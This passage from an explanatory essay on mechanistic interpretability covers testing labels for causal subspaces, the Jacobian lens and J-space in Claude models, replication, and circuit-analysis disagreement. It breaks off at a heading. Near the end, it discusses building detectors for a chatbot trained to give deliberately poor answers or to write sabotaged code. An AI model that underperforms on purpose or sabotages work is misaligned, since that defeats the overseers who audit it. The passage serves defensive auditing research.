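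But a successful swap of this kind also fits another label. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 31 + 57 = 88. Copying the subspace from a run in which it accepted a correct sum may make it accept this one, whether the subspace carries the fact that the sum is correct or only the model's decision to accept it. The labels make different predictions only when the model is wrong:

| Statement | Model's judgement | If the subspace carries truth | If it carries the judgement |
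|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 = 68 | Correct | "correct" | "correct" |
| 31 + 57 = 88 | Incorrect | "correct" | "incorrect" |
| 23 + 45 = 69 | Correct | "incorrect" | "correct" |
| 31 + 57 = 78 | Incorrect | "incorrect" | "incorrect" |

The paper trained two probes on the subspace, one to decode whether a statement was true and the other to decode what the model would answer. On held-out statements, the truth probe did no better than chance, while the answer probe was always right. The subspace therefore carried the model's answer. When prompted to reason step by step, the models corrected their mistakes without using this subspace.

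The result of this test depends on which statements are held out. If a model answers 90% of them correctly, a probe on a subspace that carries only the model's answer will decode the truth with about 90% accuracy. Chance performance suggests that the models' answers on the held-out statements were right only about half the time. A researcher with a more accurate model would have to include enough statements that the model gets wrong to get such a clear result.

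The truth direction in Gemma passes this test. When the model was instructed to deceive, only 40% of its answers were factually correct, but the direction still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, so it can't just encode the model's answer.

If deleting truth-related features changes a model's answers, the features may carry information about truth or may just make the model more likely to say "True", and it is hard to tell which. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the 16 features that affected both the truth direction and the answer, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The deletion seems to have made the model more likely to say "False" in general.

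The accuracy figures, however, give the label "truth" some support. The number of factually correct answers fell by 58, from 322 to 264. Since 90 answers changed in total, 74 must have gone from correct to wrong and 16 from wrong to correct. At least 70 of the 86 changes from "True" to "False" were therefore on true statements, even though true statements made up less than half of those the model had originally called true. A general push towards "False" would not disproportionately affect true statements like this.

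To test a label, researchers should list the other labels that fit their training data, such as the model's answer, its confidence or the wording of the prompt. They can then choose inputs that distinguish these labels and write down what result they would expect from a swap under each one. Decoding a variable from the subspace isn't enough, because a subspace with many dimensions can carry several variables, and the decoded one may not be the one that changes the output.

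### A plane doesn't come with axes

People often try to read a subspace one axis at a time, but swapping the whole subspace can't tell them which axes to use.

Imagine a plane that carries the number and tense of a verb. The first coordinate is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the second is −1 for past and 1 for present. A singular past verb is at (−1, −1) and a plural past verb is at (1, −1). Now rotate the axes by 45°, so that they point along

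a = (1, 1)/√2 and b = (1, −1)/√2.

On the new axes, the same two verbs have the coordinates (−1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41). Someone reading axis a would find plural present verbs at one end, singular past verbs at the other, and everything else in the middle. That description would be an odd label, but a and b together contain the same information as number and tense.

Swapping the whole plane moves the activation from the first verb's position to the second's, whichever axes we use to describe it. In general, if the columns of Q are the original axes and R is a rotation within the subspace, the new axes are QR, and

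(QR)(QR)ᵀ = QRRᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ.

The projection onto a subspace is the same whichever basis describes it, so every swap or deletion of the whole subspace gives the same result. Emneby and colleagues note that DAS finds a subspace "with no preferred basis within it", so they compared planes by their principal angles instead of matching individual axes.

Given a hypothesis about the variables, swapping along single lines within the plane can provide evidence about the axes. Swapping only along the number axis changes the singular past verb to plural past, at (1, −1). Swapping only along a adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0), which is neither singular nor plural and neither past nor present. If the model changes the number cleanly after the first swap but not the second, that is evidence for the number axis.

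Some subspaces have no correct axes. If a network represents the hours of a clock as points on a circle, rotating the axes only changes which hour we call zero. We can still label the whole plane "time of day" and predict what swapping the activations in it will do.

Training can also find different subspaces that work equally well. When Fadnavis and colleagues trained their four-dimensional mediator five times, the resulting subspaces were 12° to 34° apart, but deleting any of them lowered accuracy to 2% or less.

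### Can people read it?

Methods that do propose axes need an additional assumption, usually sparsity. Suppose some inputs have a number but no tense, such as a noun on its own at (1, 0). This input has one non-zero coordinate on the original axes but two, (0.71, 0.71), on the rotated axes. A method that minimizes the number of non-zero coordinates will therefore select the original axes. Sparse autoencoders choose directions this way, but the sparsest description may not be the easiest for people to understand.

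*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a model's weights. The method splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read from one direction and write to another. The pieces are trained to add up to the original matrix, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, including combinations chosen to do the most damage, must also leave the output nearly unchanged.

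They did this for a language model with 67 million parameters and judged the pieces about as interpretable as the features of transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer using sparse features. For instance, a pair of pieces in one attention layer detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

*Intruder detection* is one way to test such a judgement. A person sees several texts on which a piece is highly active, mixed with one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. With five texts, guessing is right 20% of the time, so it would give about 8 correct answers in 40 trials, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Getting 20 correct would be strong evidence that the active texts have something recognisable in common.

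This test doesn't require a label, so it can show that a subspace is readable before anyone has described its meaning. But people might spot the intruder from an irrelevant property, such as its length or topic, and the test doesn't measure how the subspace affects the output. For a subspace with several dimensions, researchers also have to decide how to select the texts, for example by choosing inputs whose activations are close together within the subspace.

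*Prediction from labels* is more demanding. One person writes a label after seeing some examples, and another, who sees only the label, predicts which new inputs will activate the subspace or what swapping it will do. For the customer-service chatbot in the first section, a German complaint about a hotel in Paris would distinguish the labels "French" and "France". If the second person predicts the effects of swaps correctly, the label is informative about what the subspace does, as well as about what people can decode from it.

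Both tests should include random subspaces, mixed in so that participants don't know which are which, because people are good at finding patterns in short lists of examples, including patterns that arose by chance. For the prediction test, it also helps to compare the real label with one from another subspace, since a vague label such as "common words" might score well for almost any subspace.

Editing a model can also test a label. Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. They present this as a proof of concept. A successful edit is good evidence for a label if the researchers predicted what would change and what would stay the same.

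In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for interpretable subspaces without choosing axes inside them. Their method rotates the activation space and splits it into perpendicular subspaces so that, within each one, every activation lies close to at least one other. If a subspace holds only the previous token, the activations for all texts in which that token is "the" lie near the same point. If the subspace also holds other information, these activations spread out. The method merges two subspaces when they share too much information.

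In a toy model, 40 features shared 12 dimensions and were split into two groups, each with at most one active feature at a time. The method found one six-dimensional subspace for each group. In GPT-2, Huang and Hahn tested whether known pieces of information, such as the previous token, were concentrated in one subspace. They swapped the subspaces one at a time and scored how unevenly the effects were distributed, from 0 if all subspaces had equal effects to nearly 1 if one had almost all of the effect. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for randomly rotated subspaces and 0.38 for the better of two divisions by principal components. Of their 15 scores, 12 were above 0.6, which they consider satisfactory.

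These scores show that the subspaces correspond to variables researchers already knew about. To judge whether subspaces are interpretable more generally, Huang and Hahn use a method that finds inputs with similar activations in a subspace, so that a person can see what the inputs have in common. They report that many of the subspaces are interpretable, and that each tends to carry the same kind of information across inputs. This is encouraging, but finding a pattern in examples one has already seen is easier than predicting new ones.

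Another approach is to translate an unlabelled causal subspace into sparse-autoencoder features that already have labels. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* finds that whether this works depends on the model, site and set of features, and that the geometry of the features predicts it well. The translation failed completely for Fadnavis and colleagues, who steered Gemma with up to 100 of the features closest to their mediator and found almost no effect, although deleting the mediator itself had a severe effect. A failed translation may only mean that the autoencoder lacks the right features, so it doesn't prove that people can't interpret the subspace.

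### Reporting a subspace that nobody can name

A subspace that passes causal tests but has no label can still support an existence claim. The report might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Swapping subspace A, which has 12 dimensions, changed the answer as intended on 71% of new pairs, compared with 3% for random subspaces matched for dimension and size of change. We tested the labels "truth", "the model's answer" and "answer format" on 200 inputs where the labels imply different outcomes. None predicted the effects of swaps better than always guessing the most common outcome, so we don't know what subspace A carries.

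The neutral name matters because readers tend to remember a name and forget the caveats. Unlike "the arithmetic truth subspace", "the subspace we trained to correct arithmetic judgements" would also be accurate, because it describes only the training and not the content.

Researchers should give the result relative to the controls, like Steele and colleagues, who count only the effect beyond that of a random subspace. Researchers can also report what a probe decodes from the subspace, as long as they say that the decoded information may not be what produces the effect. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* could have reported that the models' answers were perfectly decodable from its subspace even if nobody had chosen a label for it.

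"We found no label" is a safer conclusion than "the subspace is illegible". Another team might choose better examples and find a label, or the subspace might carry several variables that are easy to read separately. Publishing the subspace with its test pairs and the results of each swap lets other researchers test new labels without searching for the subspace again.

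## A tested case, the J-space of Claude models

Most researchers in the previous sections found a subspace first and looked for a label afterwards. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) started with the labels, which were the tokens in the vocabulary of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They calculated a direction in activation space for each token and then tested what these directions do. The *J-space* is their name for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions.

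Editing activations along the J-space directions changes Claude's answers, often in the way one would expect from the words that label them. But there are more directions than dimensions, so the finding can't be stated as a claim about a low-rank subspace. The method also supplies the labels, which makes it harder to tell what we can learn about the network from them.

### A direction for every word

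An older method, the *logit lens*, treats an activation inside the network as if it were the final one and scores each possible next token from it. This works poorly in earlier layers, which may store the same information along different directions. The *Jacobian lens* corrects for the difference by measuring how small changes to an activation affect the final activations.

A *Jacobian* is a matrix of slopes. Here it lists how fast each entry of the final residual stream, at position t′, changes with each entry of the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 short texts:

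J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

The average includes later positions because a concept may affect what the model says several words on. To read an activation, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh)),

where W_U contains the final-layer vector u of every token, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The top of the resulting list is a set of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

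Each token also has a *lens vector*, v = J_ℓᵀu. Adding a small vector δ to the activation raises the token's score by about v · δ, averaged over contexts. Suppose u = (1, 0) and the rows of J_ℓ are (0.2, 1) and (1, 0). Then v = (0.2, 1), so the token's score depends mostly on the second entry of the activation at this layer. For the activation (0, 3), the Jacobian lens gives the token a score of 3, while the logit lens gives it 0.

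When a question requires the model to identify Mars and recall its colour, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. A third method, the *tuned lens*, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, and shows "red" from layer 38 onwards (the paper numbers layers by percentage of depth). The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but on two-step questions, deleting its vector for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as deleting the vector from either of the other methods. As with the unpenalised probes of Emneby and colleagues, the method that predicted best was poor at identifying the directions the network uses.

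### Many directions, few at a time

In the middle layers, the lens vectors span most or all of the residual stream. A claim about their span would therefore be trivial, because almost any activation can be written as a combination of enough lens vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by limiting the combinations. An activation belongs to the J-space if it is a weighted sum of at most k lens vectors, with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less.

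If the lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in a plane, and k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. It contains (3, 0) and (0, 2) but not their sum, (3, 2), or the negative of the first, (−3, 0). A subspace would have to contain all four points, so the J-space isn't a subspace. With more dimensions and a larger k, each choice of k lens vectors gives a cone instead of a ray, and the J-space is the union of all these cones.

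An activation is split into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. For (3, 2), the nearest point is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 2). The formula QQᵀh can't compute this split with a fixed Q, because the choice of words depends on the activation. The remainder in this example lies along another lens vector, so "outside the J-space" only means left over after the best k words. The paper's formal appendix also projects onto the full span of the k vectors, which permits negative coefficients and so gives a different split for some activations.

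The team estimated how many lens vectors are active at once by adding them one at a time until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction from an equally large set would. The table gives this count for the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, along with other counts that readers might confuse with it.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Dimensions that all the lens vectors span | Most or all of the residual stream |
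| Lens vectors active at one position | About 25 (median) |
| Variance they explain beyond random directions | At most 10% |
| Dimensions that a swap of two words changes | 2 |

The J-space has no rank in the usual sense, so none of these figures is its rank. Each experiment can still be low-rank and be reported as such, as long as the figure for one pair of words isn't extended to the whole set.

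### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

To swap two words, the experimenter puts their lens vectors in the columns of a matrix V and finds the amounts c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. These amounts are the coefficients that best reproduce h within the plane of the two vectors. Exchanging the two amounts gives

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ(c) is c with its entries in the opposite order. For example, let "spider" have the lens vector (1, 0, 0) and "ant" have (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3.6, 0.8, 2) contains 3 of "spider", 1 of "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 2). After the swap it contains 1 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which makes it (2.8, 2.4, 2).

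The new value doesn't come from running the model on a second input, so this isn't an interchange intervention as defined earlier. The edited activation may therefore differ from any the model produces when it processes text about ants.

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the text, but when the team swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space at every position, the model answered "6". The team tested 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step like this one, swapping that step for a randomly chosen alternative. The intended answer ranked first in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

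The vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", in which case the swap could be changing the answer directly. To check this, the team also swapped the vectors for the answers and varied the layers at which they made each swap. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the intermediate swap had worked only through overlap with the answer vectors, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

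An arithmetic problem provides evidence that depends less on the lens. As Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranks 21 first around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 near the end. The team then changed each number using a difference between average activations, a method that doesn't use lens vectors. Changing the 21 altered the answer when the team intervened around layer 71, changing the 42 altered it around layer 79, and changing the 49 altered it only in the last few layers.

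### The J-space part against the rest

These swaps show that lens vectors affect answers, but other directions that carry the same concept might affect them just as much. Gurnee and colleagues therefore obtained each concept's vector by another method and split it in two.

In the first experiment, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 lens vectors accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of the resulting vector. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to change its choice by swapping along either the J-space part of the vector or the rest, with both edits scaled to the same size. An edit counted as a success if the new item, which hadn't been among the ten most likely answers, reached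 the top five.

In the second experiment, they used 90 two-step questions and obtained a vector for each intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it. The 25 lens vectors accounted for about 10–15% of the variance. Success meant that the intended answer came first.

An edit outside the J-space can still act through it if later layers write the concept back into it. To test for this, the team repeated the edits outside the J-space while *clamping* the J-space, which means holding the concept's lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run.

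| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The rest of the vector is a more demanding control than a random direction, since it comes from the same concept and contains most of that concept's variance. But the first experiment doesn't show how much each part contributes in an ordinary run, because the 59% and 5% come from edits scaled to the same size. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance and therefore √0.065 ≈ 0.25 of the vector's length, while the rest has √0.935 ≈ 0.97. Equal scaling enlarges the J-space part nearly four times relative to the rest.

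The way the lens is built also explains much of the first result. By definition, the lens vector for "rugby" is the direction that, on average, most strongly pushes the model to say "rugby". If "rugby" is among the 16 words in the J-space part, the remainder is nearly perpendicular to that vector, so to first order it has almost no average effect on whether the model says the word. We should therefore expect a large gap on a task that consists of saying the word. Gurnee and colleagues also expect lens readings to be related to verbal report "by construction".

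The clamp may be circular here too. In the last few layers, the lens vectors are nearly the same as the vectors that score the output words. The team describes clamping "at every position and layer". If that includes the last few layers, the clamp holds constant the score of the word whose rise they were measuring, so the effect has to vanish.

The two-step questions avoid both problems. The lens vector for "spider" is defined by its effect on the word "spider", which doesn't imply that later layers will use it to look up how many legs a spider has. Clamping "spider" also doesn't directly fix the score of "6". The fall from 28% to 6% is therefore good evidence that edits to the rest mostly work by changing the J-space in later layers. We would still want to know whether the clamped words, up to 25 associated with each concept, ever included the answer.

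### Which tasks depend on it

A causal claim about the J-space also has to state the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in different languages and swapped the names of two languages in the J-space at the tokens of the question. With "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence among the Spanish ones. "Spanish" was about equally prominent in the lens in all these tasks, so its presence there didn't show which tasks used it.

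This swap didn't change the passage's tokens, so the model could still have taken the language from them when it continued the text. A second experiment edited every position in eleven passages of fixed line width. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer about the width from 46 to 65. When asked for only the number's first letter, the model changed its answer from F to S. The swap didn't affect where the model broke lines when it continued the passage, but the lens showed no numbers in that task even before the swap, so there was little to exchange. Together, the two experiments make it likely that the model can use a language or a line width without its J-space label, though each has a gap.

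A word's rank in the lens also doesn't reliably show whether the text has the property the word names, or whether the model has detected that property. When the team told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Real past-tense sentences moved a similar probe for tense by six standard deviations, but the word "past" remained far down the lens's list.

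The team ran a broader test by deleting the ten most active lens vectors at each position throughout a band of layers, except those for the words that the intact model was most likely to output next. With the heaviest deletion, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Performance barely dropped on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. On summarising, translating and writing sonnets, it fell well below the level of the intact Haiku 4.5. School maths problems were much less affected when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

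The team compared the deletion with deleting random directions on two-step questions and ordinary text, at one of three strengths. For the wider set of tasks, they used Haiku 4.5 as the reference, and that comparison doesn't show how much an equally large deletion elsewhere would hurt performance. General damage could produce part of this pattern, because a sonnet is easier to spoil than a choice between four answers. Size alone is unlikely to explain all of it, because deletions of matched size had little effect in a separate experiment on how the models describe experiences.

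A stricter control would match how the deleted subspace is chosen as well as its size. It would rotate all the lens vectors together, which preserves the angles between them, and delete the ten rotated vectors that are most active at each position. Gurnee and colleagues used such a rotated set as a control when looking for attention heads that move J-space content between positions. When they deleted the 1% of heads that moved this content best, the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept fell from 54% to 9%. Deleting the same number of random heads from the same layers didn't reduce it.

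### How far to trust the words

Every lens vector is labeled, before anyone has studied it, with a word that it makes the model more likely to say, on average. Swapping vectors can test whether a vector also represents the concept that people associate with its word. If the vector for "France" represents the country, replacing it with the vector for "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent together.

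Gurnee and colleagues tried this with countries, months, animals and numbers, using four questions for each. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. Doubling its strength raised the total to 101. Failures were most common when the original word was only weakly active, so the model may store small numbers along directions that don't match their tokens, or may calculate with them outside the J-space.

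Even a correct label may not specify what a vector does at a given layer. In one experiment, a sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name the country it implied in one task and a different country in another. Deleting the vector for "France" in layers 38 to 54 barely affected the first task, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" in the second. Deleting the vector in layers 75 to 92 made "France" less likely in both. The vector seems to help the model avoid the word in the earlier layers and say it in the later ones. These results are averages over 63 such sentences and questions, not just the France example.

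Related words can also appear in the lens as a group. After the model read "shark" at the start of a list, the lens showed "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". In lists of 80 related words, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of those already read appeared at any one time across the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. Twenty-five active lens vectors are therefore not 25 separate thoughts, since an active "whale" may just be part of how the model represents sea animals.

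Some concepts have no lens vector because they take more than one token. "Blackmail", for instance, shows up as "black". The team built directions for longer words from the average activation just before each word would naturally occur. Using these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the first tokens of the names couldn't do this. So the J-space as defined leaves out directions that have the same kind of effect as those it includes.

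The team also notes that a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them to one another, and that at some positions the top words make no sense. It hasn't measured how often this happens. Even excluding the features that mainly trigger the next word, at most about 15% of a sparse autoencoder's features were closely aligned with a few lens vectors. Many of the others tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range. Joshi and colleagues warn about this streetlight effect, in which a method that starts from words finds the part of the network that words describe.

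### What averaging selects

The lens depends on an average of Jacobians, and an average needn't resemble any of the matrices that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive. For a direction v of length one, they write the size of its average effect as a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

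The first factor, a, is the average size of the response to moving the activation along v. The *lag coherence*, ρ_τ, is the share of that response that remains after averaging over later token positions. The *context coherence*, ρ_c, is the share that then remains after averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose moving along direction A always produces the same response, of size 2. Moving along direction B produces a response of size 10, which points one way in 55% of contexts and the opposite way in the other 45%. The average response for B is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1, so A has the larger effect in the average Jacobian, even though B's effect is five times as large in every context.

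Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers that tracked three hidden variables. They varied how long each variable persisted, how it changed from token to token, and how often a second variable reversed its meaning. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. Even in these toy models with easy tasks, the transformers' coherences sometimes differed a lot from the theoretical values.

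If the theory carries over to Claude, the lens will tend to miss variables whose effect depends on the context, even important ones. A word's absence from the J-space is then weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept. The theory also gives a reason to discount a structural finding that Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the network broadcasts J-space content to many components. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the next MLP amplified lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but it didn't especially amplify the output directions of single neurons. Some amplification is to be expected because the lens vectors were chosen by averaging, which favours directions with large responses. The experiment on attention heads is better evidence for broadcasting, since it had a control and measured what the model did.

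The J-space's small share of the variance, at most 10%, is a measurement of Claude and doesn't follow from the method. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. For example, suppose an activation has two independent entries and the output equals the second. The Jacobian is (0, 1) whatever the activations are, so the method always selects the second entry. That entry holds 1% of the variance if the two variances are 99 and 1, and 99% if they are 1 and 99. The small share also doesn't make the J-space more or less important, for the same reason that the top principal components of GPT-2 were a poor guide to what the model depends on.

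The theory mainly describes the directions along which the average Jacobian has the largest effects. A word's lens vector is a mixture of these directions, each weighted by the size of its effect and by how closely the result matches the word. The theory therefore applies to the J-space only indirectly.

### Replication and the word "workspace"

The paper's title refers to *global workspace theory*, which holds that a small part of the information in the brain becomes available to many processes at once. Anthropic invited outside comments, including from two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, see many parallels, including limited capacity and the use of one representation for many tasks. They also point out that the J-space "is not even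 a linear subspace" but a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else, whereas their theory predicts a dedicated type of neuron in the brain.

The two neuroscientists suspected that the figure of 25 was too high, because several words may describe aspects of the same thing. The team added experiments with word lists after the first draft of the commentary, and the results support this suspicion.

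Calling the J-space a "workspace" adds an interpretation beyond the word labels. The term implies something about how the rest of the network writes to these directions and reads from them, which a successful swap of two words doesn't establish. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the whole architecture of the theory, and they note that it has no clearly separate input processors and no recurrent loops within a single pass. The result on two-step questions can be stated without the term. Swapping the J-space part of an intermediate concept's vector produced the intended answer in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. That description includes no claim about rank, and it would remain true even if the word labels were misleading.

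The same collection includes a commentary by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, with an independent replication of some of the findings. Nanda and two collaborators used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and averaged the Jacobian over only 25 texts, though Anthropic's own tests found that ten were enough to beat the other two lenses.

Nanda thinks the lens is a noisy approximation to the directions in which a model stores intermediate results, and he expects the noise to matter more for interventions than for reading. Deleting a lens vector may remove only part of a concept while disturbing something unrelated. He finds the swaps on multi-step questions the most convincing evidence but considers another explanation for some of them. A model might combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with one for "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying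 France. In Claude, the difference in depth between swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer counts against this explanation. In Qwen, however, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined.

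## Whether others can check the claim or use it in an audit

The replication in Qwen was one kind of audit, in which a second team repeated the work and compared the results. Another kind inspects the model itself. A subspace is useful for that if it lets an inspector detect a property of the model that its outputs don't reveal.

A subspace can be useful in an audit without others being able to reproduce it, and vice versa. In the earlier model that adds up random numbers for 50,000 words, anyone can repeat the swap along the total's direction, but an auditor learns little from that direction beyond what the model's decision to accept or reject a text already shows. Another team's subspace might reliably flag sabotaged code in cases where the team knows the answer, even if other teams that repeat the search find different subspaces or none.

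### How far competent analysts disagree

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much findings about circuits depend on choices that a competent analyst could defend. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly produces a behaviour. The EU's AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and a circuit is useful as documentation only if a second analyst would file a compatible one.

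Mahale used GPT-2 Small and the task with Mary and John, and varied seven choices:

- what the search for a circuit tries to preserve
- what replaces the deleted parts
- which altered prompts supply the replacement values
- how to score a circuit
- how high the score has to be
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from published software. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed". Of 15,840 combinations of options, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required score.

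The *flip rate* is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If seven out of ten analysts say "early" and three say "late", 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 47%.

| What Mahale held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Replacement method | 70.1% |
| Scoring method | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, also removed from the statement | 27.1% |

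The most common finding, from 41.1% of the analyses, was a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was a sparse circuit in the late layers. These findings contradict each other, even though they describe the same model on the same task.

Mahale proposes treating a statement as fit to file at tolerance α if at least 1 − α of the defensible analyses agree on it. The loosest tolerance in the study, 0.2, requires 80% agreement. Even a simplified statement with two possible versions reached only 72.9%.

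The 27.1% flip rate makes the circuits look more stable than most of them were because it includes the two largest sizes, at which every analysis gave the same statement. At each smaller size, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%, with the size label kept in the statement. The discovered circuits still weren't arbitrary, since with size fixed their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

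The analysts described different mechanisms, not the same mechanism in different words. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections, and two circuits agreed on which examples they got right barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.015).

The shares don't measure how often real analysts would disagree, because Mahale gave every surviving combination equal weight. One of the four scoring methods accounts for 52% of these combinations, since the other three usually found no circuit that met the required score. The rule also favours vague statements, because every analyst would agree that "some circuit exists". A high level of agreement is therefore worth reporting only for a statement that could have been false.

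### From circuits to subspaces

Mahale's numbers come from circuits in one model on one task, with a second model planned, so they don't transfer to subspaces. But analysts who look for a subspace face many of the same choices, including the prompts, replacement values and outcome measure, and they also have to choose a rank and a training objective. Even the penalty on a probe's weights can change the result, as it did in Llama-2-7B.

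A second team can check the claim by testing the same subspace or by searching for one again. If the first team publishes the projection matrix, the site, the test pairs and the outcome measure, a team that repeats the test has few choices left to make and should get nearly the same effect. A team that repeats the search may well find a different subspace that works equally well, as Fadnavis and colleagues did when they repeated their training.

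Suppose 100 defensible searches at one site return 100 different subspaces, and 97 have a larger effect on new pairs than matched controls. Under Mahale's rule with a tolerance of 0.05, the claim that the site contains a subspace with a larger effect than its controls would pass, but the claim that any particular one of them is *the* subspace would fail. An existence claim may therefore be more stable than a claim about which layers produce a behaviour, but testing this would require such a study.

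### Proposed guidelines

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the field to agree on how to check findings like these. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods made their results incomparable.

They propose a public platform to collect replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit into papers. The community would use these to write guidelines, such as running every method on a randomised model, or reporting results on random examples instead of favourable ones. Auditors would weigh each claim by tracing the experiments, assumptions and other claims it depends on. The proposal is partly modelled on GRADE, a system doctors use to rate how certain the evidence for a treatment is.

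Many of the individual checks are well established, and earlier sections described cases where they changed the conclusion, but the system as a whole is only a proposal. Lan and colleagues say nobody should adopt or trust it until people have tested and refined it in practice, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Mahale's rule is further along because it has at least produced a measurement.

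### Detecting a property without knowing what the subspace means

An inspector can use a subspace as a detector without having a label for it. One example is the 12-dimensional subspace A from the sample report, which nobody could name. Suppose a company trained one version of its chatbot to give poor answers deliberately, so it has 2,000 conversations in which it knows whether the bot did so. It can fit a classifier to the subspace's 12 coordinates on half of the conversations and choose a cut-off at which few honest answers trigger an alarm. It can then measure how often the detector is right on the other half.

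The detector doesn't need to be causal either, since a probe can pick up a variable that the model ignores. It does need to be calibrated on cases that have known answers and resemble the ones the inspector will meet. If people had a label for what subspace A carries, they could predict which new kinds of conversation would cause the detector to make errors. Without one, they have to collect cases with known answers for each kind.

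Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when bad answers are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of bad answers (its *sensitivity*) and 5% of good ones (its *false positive rate*). If 100 of 10,000 answers are bad (a *base rate* of 1%), the detector flags 95 bad answers and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

In general, with sensitivity s, false positive rate f and base rate b, the share of correct alarms is

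sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

| Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 5% | 4% |

The first row shows why results on a balanced test set can mislead. For the same detector, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 95% to 16% when only the base rate changes.

An alarm can be useful even if only 16% of the answers it flags are bad. It reduces the number of answers someone has to read from 10,000 to 590, and those 590 include nearly all the bad ones. But a flag without further investigation is a poor basis for concluding that a model has behaved badly.

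### Auditing games

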